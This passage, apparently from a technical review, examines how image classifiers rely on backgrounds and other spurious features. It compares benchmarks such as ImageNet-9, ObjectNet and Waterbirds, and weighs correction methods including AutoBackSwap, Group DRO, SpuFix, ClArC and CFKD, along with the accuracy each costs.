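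The comparison has two weaknesses. ObjectNet changes the rotation of objects and the viewpoint as well as the background, so a network could do worse on it without depending more on backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues also divided each network's ObjectNet accuracy by its ImageNet accuracy to allow for differences in general accuracy, but this ratio still tends to be lower for weaker networks. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-D results, the ratio for two ordinary classifiers is 0.43 for VGG19 and 0.50 for the more accurate Wide ResNet-101. Using effective robustness would have avoided this problem.

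The same results allow a small direct comparison between an edited-background test and real photographs:

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-9 (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 62.8 | 74.8 | 27.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 27.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 67.0 | 84.9 | 31.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 32.3 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 78.9 | 32.7 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 34.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 82.5 | 34.8 |
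| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.5 | 83.1 | 42.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 79.6 | 43.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 85.2 | 54.9 |

ImageNet accuracy and ObjectNet accuracy rank the seven ordinary classifiers in the same order, and they also agree on the order of the three CLIP models. ImageNet-9 accuracy is a worse predictor of ObjectNet accuracy. DenseNet-161 has the highest ImageNet-9 score of the ordinary classifiers but ranks only fifth of the seven on ObjectNet. ImageNet-9 also doesn't explain CLIP's advantage, since CLIP ViT-B/16 scores about the same as DenseNet-161 on ImageNet-9 but 23 points higher on ObjectNet. Ten models are too few to settle the question, and ImageNet-9 accuracy is not the same as the background gap, but I see no sign in the table that results on the edited pictures add much to what ordinary accuracy already predicts.

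Larger studies of other artificial tests have mostly found that sensitivity is a poor predictor of failure on new data. Taori and colleagues compared effective robustness on edited images with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for blur, noise and similar damage, and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. They note that a specific edit might still predict a specific shift, even if averages over many edits don't. Blur and brightness changes, for example, were better predictors than most, but training on them did not make models much more robust to the natural shifts.

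*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. One of its measurements was whether each network classified by shape or by texture when the two conflicted, as in a picture of a bear with a clock's texture. None of the preferences it measured predicted accuracy across ordinary, damaged, redrawn and adversarial images, and several correlations from earlier studies disappeared once all the networks had the same architecture.

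Changing how much a network relies on backgrounds and measuring the effect would give better evidence than any of these correlations. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations*, Ryali, Schwab and Morcos (2021) removed or replaced some of the backgrounds while training networks on unlabelled images. The networks did better on ImageNet-9 and also on two sets of unedited images, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. But their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also rose by about 1 to 2 points, so some of the improvement may come from the networks being better overall.

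None of these studies added an unrelated object to a scene, and no published study appears to compare distractor scores with effective robustness on natural shifts across many models. A good test of this link would need natural photographs in which nearby objects vary but the labelled object looks much the same. It would also need distractors chosen without using any single model's errors, because the ranking of CLIP and ImageNet models on CounterAnimal largely reversed when a different classifier was used to choose the hard backgrounds.

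## Can the sensitivity be trained away?

Training can make a classifier much less sensitive to backgrounds or to another known irrelevant feature. The remedies change the training images, the training loss, or the trained network. All of them remove evidence the classifier was using, so accuracy can fall on ordinary photographs, where that evidence usually indicated the right label.

### Changing the training images

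The most direct remedy is to make the irrelevant feature useless during training. Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on pictures from their nine-class set in which every object had a background from a random class. It was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than a network trained on the original photographs when tested on random-class backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate when each background came from the next class on the list. On backgrounds alone it scored about 15 percent, close to the 11 percent expected from guessing. The size of the hidden object may explain why it scored slightly above chance.

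The new network lost at least 11 points of accuracy on the original photographs. The comparison network scored 53.6 percent with random backgrounds, so the new one must have scored about 71 percent there. Its scores on the five test sets that show the object, including the originals, were within 3.8 points of each other, so it scored at most 75 percent on the originals, compared with 86.0 percent for the comparison network. Part of the loss may come from training only on pasted pictures.

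To swap backgrounds, someone first has to outline the objects. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, reduce this work to a few hundred rough outlines. Their method, AutoBackSwap, has four steps:

1. Divide some of the training pictures into a 16-by-16 grid and mark the squares that contain part of the labelled object. For one dataset, a person marked 287 pictures in a little over four hours.
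2. Train a small network to predict these marks, and run it on the whole training set.
3. Cut out each object with a strict threshold, so that little background comes with it. Then remove the object from its picture with a looser threshold, so that none of it remains, and fill the hole with an image generator.
4. Train the classifier on new combinations. For each object, pick a label at random and use a background from a picture with that label. Rotate, resize and shift the object before pasting it.

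The main test was Waterbirds, the composite pictures of land and water birds. Its training set has 3,498 land birds on land, 184 land birds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Roder and Schweighofer trained networks on all four groups, and then again without the 240 birds on unusual backgrounds. They report accuracy in the worst of the four groups as well as overall. The table includes two methods explained below, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, and a 2021 method by Chang and colleagues that also edits the training images but needs an exact outline of every object:

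| Training method | Worst group, trained on all groups (%) | Overall, trained on all groups (%) | Worst group, trained without unusual pairings (%) | Overall, trained without unusual pairings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.9 | 93.6 | 33.4 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary, with heavy image alterations | 74.3 | 87.4 | 15.9 | 61.5 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 94.8 | 27.6 | 65.3 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 90.7 | 94.3 | 15.1 | 60.1 |
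| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 | 95.7 | 79.1 | 91.4 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 95.1 |

AutoBackSwap hardly needs training pictures of birds on unusual backgrounds, because it makes its own. Most of the other methods did worse than ordinary training when those pictures were missing. The heavy alterations, which included blending pictures together and changing their colours, didn't help with or without those pictures, so varying the images without targeting the background is not enough. The paper doesn't give separate accuracies for birds on their usual backgrounds, but they must be at least as high as the worst-group figures.

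Waterbirds suits AutoBackSwap unusually well because its test pictures are cut-out birds pasted onto backgrounds, the same kind of picture AutoBackSwap trains on. Roder and Schweighofer also tuned every method using validation pictures that included the unusual pairings, even for networks that never trained on those pairings.

The other two datasets contain computer-generated pictures. On Spawrious, which shows four dog breeds in six settings, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 38 points in five versions of the task and left it unchanged in the sixth. A large CLIP model with no training on the task did better than AutoBackSwap in three of the six versions, although its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 31.5 percent. In the third dataset, each type of vehicle appears in two settings in training and two different ones in testing. Worst-group accuracy was 9.5 percent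 with ordinary training, 4.8 percent with Group DRO and 87.2 percent with AutoBackSwap.

The quality of the filled-in backgrounds made little difference. On Waterbirds, filling each hole with the picture's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Marking too few squares as part of the bird did much more harm.

### Changing what training minimises

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all training images. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2 percent of the pictures, so a network can get all of them wrong and still have a low average. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, instead minimises

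the largest L(g) over all groups g

where L(g) is the average loss in group g. Suppose one network has a loss of 2.0 on the waterbirds on land and 0.05 on everything else, and another has a loss of 0.2 in every group. The averages are 0.07 and 0.2, so ordinary training prefers the first network. The largest group losses are 2.0 and 0.2, so Group DRO prefers the second. In practice, the method uses every group at each step and gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high.

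Assigning a picture to a group requires knowing its label and whether the irrelevant feature is present. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that Group DRO needs this information for every training and validation picture. A developer must therefore already suspect the feature. For example, groups based on land and water would not reveal that a classifier responds to bird feeders.

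A large network can also memorise the 56 rare pictures. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, and the method has almost nothing left to correct. Its developers therefore stop training early and penalise large weights. They also add C/√n(g) to each group's loss, where n(g) is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant. This term is about eight times as large for the group of 56 as for the group of 3,498.

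In Roder and Schweighofer's experiment, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 7.3 points and overall accuracy by 1.2 points. However, the training set contained 240 counterexamples, and the network had already learned general features from other photographs.

### Correcting a finished network

SpuFix, by Neuhaus and colleagues, changes the label scores of a trained classifier. It uses the directions that a person has marked as spurious for each label, such as the bird-feeder direction for "hummingbird". As before, α is the amount that a direction adds to the label's score, compared with an average training photograph of that label. SpuFix removes the positive amounts:

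corrected score(k) = score(k) − sum of max(α, 0) over the spurious directions of label k

In the earlier example, a feeder had an α of 4. Suppose a photograph of an empty feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird" and 6 for the next label. The correction lowers the hummingbird score to 5, so the classifier no longer outputs "hummingbird". The correction can also lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. A blurred photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder with the same scores would lose its correct label, though a sharp one might only fall from 14 to 10 and keep it.

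SpuFix needs no retraining and no new image labels. To apply it to another classifier, Neuhaus and colleagues use the training photographs of hummingbirds to find the direction in that classifier's features that varies most closely with α. They then remove the positive part of that direction's contribution.

SpuFix raised the adversarially trained ResNet-50's average AUC on Spurious ImageNet from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ImageNet accuracy by 0.6 points. Stronger classifiers improved much less. Many of them had less room to improve, and the directions SpuFix uses come from a different network, so they may match these classifiers' features less closely. The test covers features that SpuFix was built to remove, so the gain doesn't show whether it works on triggers that the original search missed.

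An instruction can correct a vision-language model, as the target-directed prompt did for models that reason. Qwen3-VL-Thinking had a worst-group accuracy of 70.6 percent on Waterbirds when Roder and Schweighofer told it to ignore the background. They report a much lower score without the instruction.

### Rerunning the methods with little data

Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods on the same networks, under conditions much harder than those in most of the original papers:

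- Group DRO continued training the whole network with more weight on the groups it handled badly.
- Deep feature reweighting retrained only the last layer, on equal numbers of pictures from each group.
- P-ClArC found the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the irrelevant feature, and removed it from every picture's features.
- RR-ClArC retrained the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.
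- Counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD, used an image generator to alter each training picture until the classifier changed its answer. A teacher then judged whether the correct label had changed too. If it hadn't, the altered picture joined the training set with its original label.

The researchers made two versions of each of four datasets, with 1,000 pictures for training and validation. In one version, the irrelevant feature matched the label in 98 percent of pictures. In the other, the feature was strongly tied to only one of the two labels. The smallest groups had eight training pictures and two validation pictures. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, kept its natural imbalance.

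Before correction, one network trained to detect tumours in tissue images had a validation accuracy of 99.0 percent. Its accuracy was 55.3 percent on a test set with equal numbers of images from every group, because it had learned which hospital each image came from.

The next table gives accuracy averaged equally over the groups, with the true group labels available to the methods that need them. The second column is the mean over all nine datasets. The squares are simple drawings in which the correct label depends on the brightness of a square and the irrelevant feature is the brightness of the background:

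| Method | Mean of nine (%) | Squares, feature tied to both labels (%) | Tumours, feature tied to one label (%) | Follicles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 51.1 | 75.4 | 72.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8 | 52.1 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 61.3 | 81.0 | 79.2 |
| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 78.6 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 79.6 | 75.1 | 79.8 |
| CFKD | 84.1 | 94.5 | 75.4 | 83.9 |

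CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, but it didn't help on one set of tumour images, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why. Only Group DRO and P-ClArC raised average group accuracy on all nine datasets.

The squares experiment shows how much accuracy a correction can lose on familiar data. Group DRO raised accuracy in the worst group from 1.8 to 50.3 percent. The average over the four groups was then only 61.3 percent, so the two common groups can't have averaged more than about 72 percent. Those two groups make up 98 percent of the pictures in data like the training set, and on such data the uncorrected network had a validation accuracy of 97.5 percent. With CFKD, accuracy was at least 88.3 percent in every group.

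Missing group labels caused further problems, though not for CFKD, which doesn't need them. Delzer and Bender tried to infer the labels by clustering heat maps of the pixels that each network used. This gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and usually only after they had drawn the clusters by hand. In one group, 20 percent of the inferred labels were right. With inferred labels, RR-ClArC scored 68.8 percent on the follicles, below the uncorrected network.

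The tiny validation groups also made it hard to choose settings. A version of the network could classify both rare validation pictures correctly by luck and still fail on the test set. This hurt P-ClArC and RR-ClArC most, because they have many settings to choose from.

CFKD had an important advantage in this ranking because its teacher, a network standing in for a human expert, was trained on balanced data, in which the irrelevant feature did not predict the label. The other methods didn't have this information. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so the study is not an independent test of it. Deep feature reweighting had to reuse pictures that the network had often already memorised, although its developers recommend separate ones. It did much better on Waterbirds, where the smallest group had 56 pictures, which suggests that the low scores here come largely from the lack of data.

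### Removing a direction or making new pictures

A follow-up paper, *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), compares two of these approaches on the same linear classifiers, trained on the features of large pretrained networks. One approach removes the spurious direction from the features, and the other retrains the classifier on generated pictures, as in CFKD. Again with all groups counted equally, removing the direction eliminated 53 percent of the remaining error on the squares and 23 percent on a hair-colour task. Retraining eliminated 85 and 71 percent.

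Bender and colleagues explain that a large network stores the same concept in several overlapping directions, so removing one direction leaves some of the concept behind. Training on new pictures can make the classifier ignore the concept wherever it is stored. The same redundancy might limit SpuFix, though SpuFix works on single label scores and the paper did not test it.

They also looked for shortcuts in a classifier that uses DINOv3 features to separate freight cars from passenger cars. They found the graffiti shortcut seen in the older ImageNet classifiers and one that Neuhaus and colleagues had not reported, a view down empty rail tracks. Retraining to correct the tracks shortcut raised average group accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 percent. The gain is uncertain because the original classifier had made only two errors on the 45 test pictures with tracks.

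Another experiment used training pictures selected so that water jets would become a shortcut for "fireboat". After retraining, accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 percent on pictures without a jet and from 98.8 to 99.3 percent on pictures with one. Correcting a shortcut therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy on the familiar pictures.

### When the context was useful

Whether a loss of accuracy on familiar pictures is worth accepting depends on how often the surroundings will mislead the classifier in use. Suppose that a share s of new photographs have random backgrounds and the rest resemble Xiao and colleagues' originals. Using the figures above, the accuracies in percent are

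ordinary training: 86.0 − 32.4s

training on random backgrounds: at most 74.7 − 3.8s

The second is higher only if s is above about 0.40. The real threshold is probably higher, because pasting damage causes some of the ordinary network's errors on random backgrounds. A developer who expects one picture in ten to have an unusual background would do better to keep the ordinary network, unless errors on those pictures are especially serious.

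The loss would mainly affect blurred, small or partly hidden objects, for which the surroundings are useful evidence. A narrower correction preserves more of this evidence. P-ClArC removes a direction for every label, even labels to which the feature is relevant, as mountains are to volcanoes. SpuFix could remove the mountain's contribution to "marmot" without changing "volcano". RR-ClArC can also limit its penalty to chosen labels.

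### Distractors that the training did not cover

Roder and Schweighofer warn that people may wrongly assume a classifier made robust to backgrounds is robust in other ways. AutoBackSwap does not address misleading features on the object itself, such as graffiti on a freight car. It might help with a bird feeder, because the person marking the grid would mark only the bird, and the feeder would then appear in the background behind other objects. But if the bird is perched on the feeder, some grid squares will contain both.

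Correcting one irrelevant feature can also leave others that nobody was looking for. While clustering heat maps, Delzer and Bender found a black bar across some tumour images, all with the same label. In their photographs of faces, the clusters often followed background colour instead of the feature they meant to correct. They had introduced or selected one irrelevant feature per dataset, but the small samples contained others by accident.

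Most of these methods also target features that correlate with a label. Random backgrounds remove that correlation, but they may not remove the interference that feature contamination could cause.

None of these experiments measured how a corrected classifier responds to an unrelated object pasted beside the labelled one. To find out whether the benefit extends to new distractors, a tester could add televisions and umbrellas to the training pictures, then compare the flip rate for those objects with the rate for clocks and suitcases, which the network had not seen as distractors. If only the first rate fell, the network would have learned to ignore televisions and umbrellas but not distractors in general.
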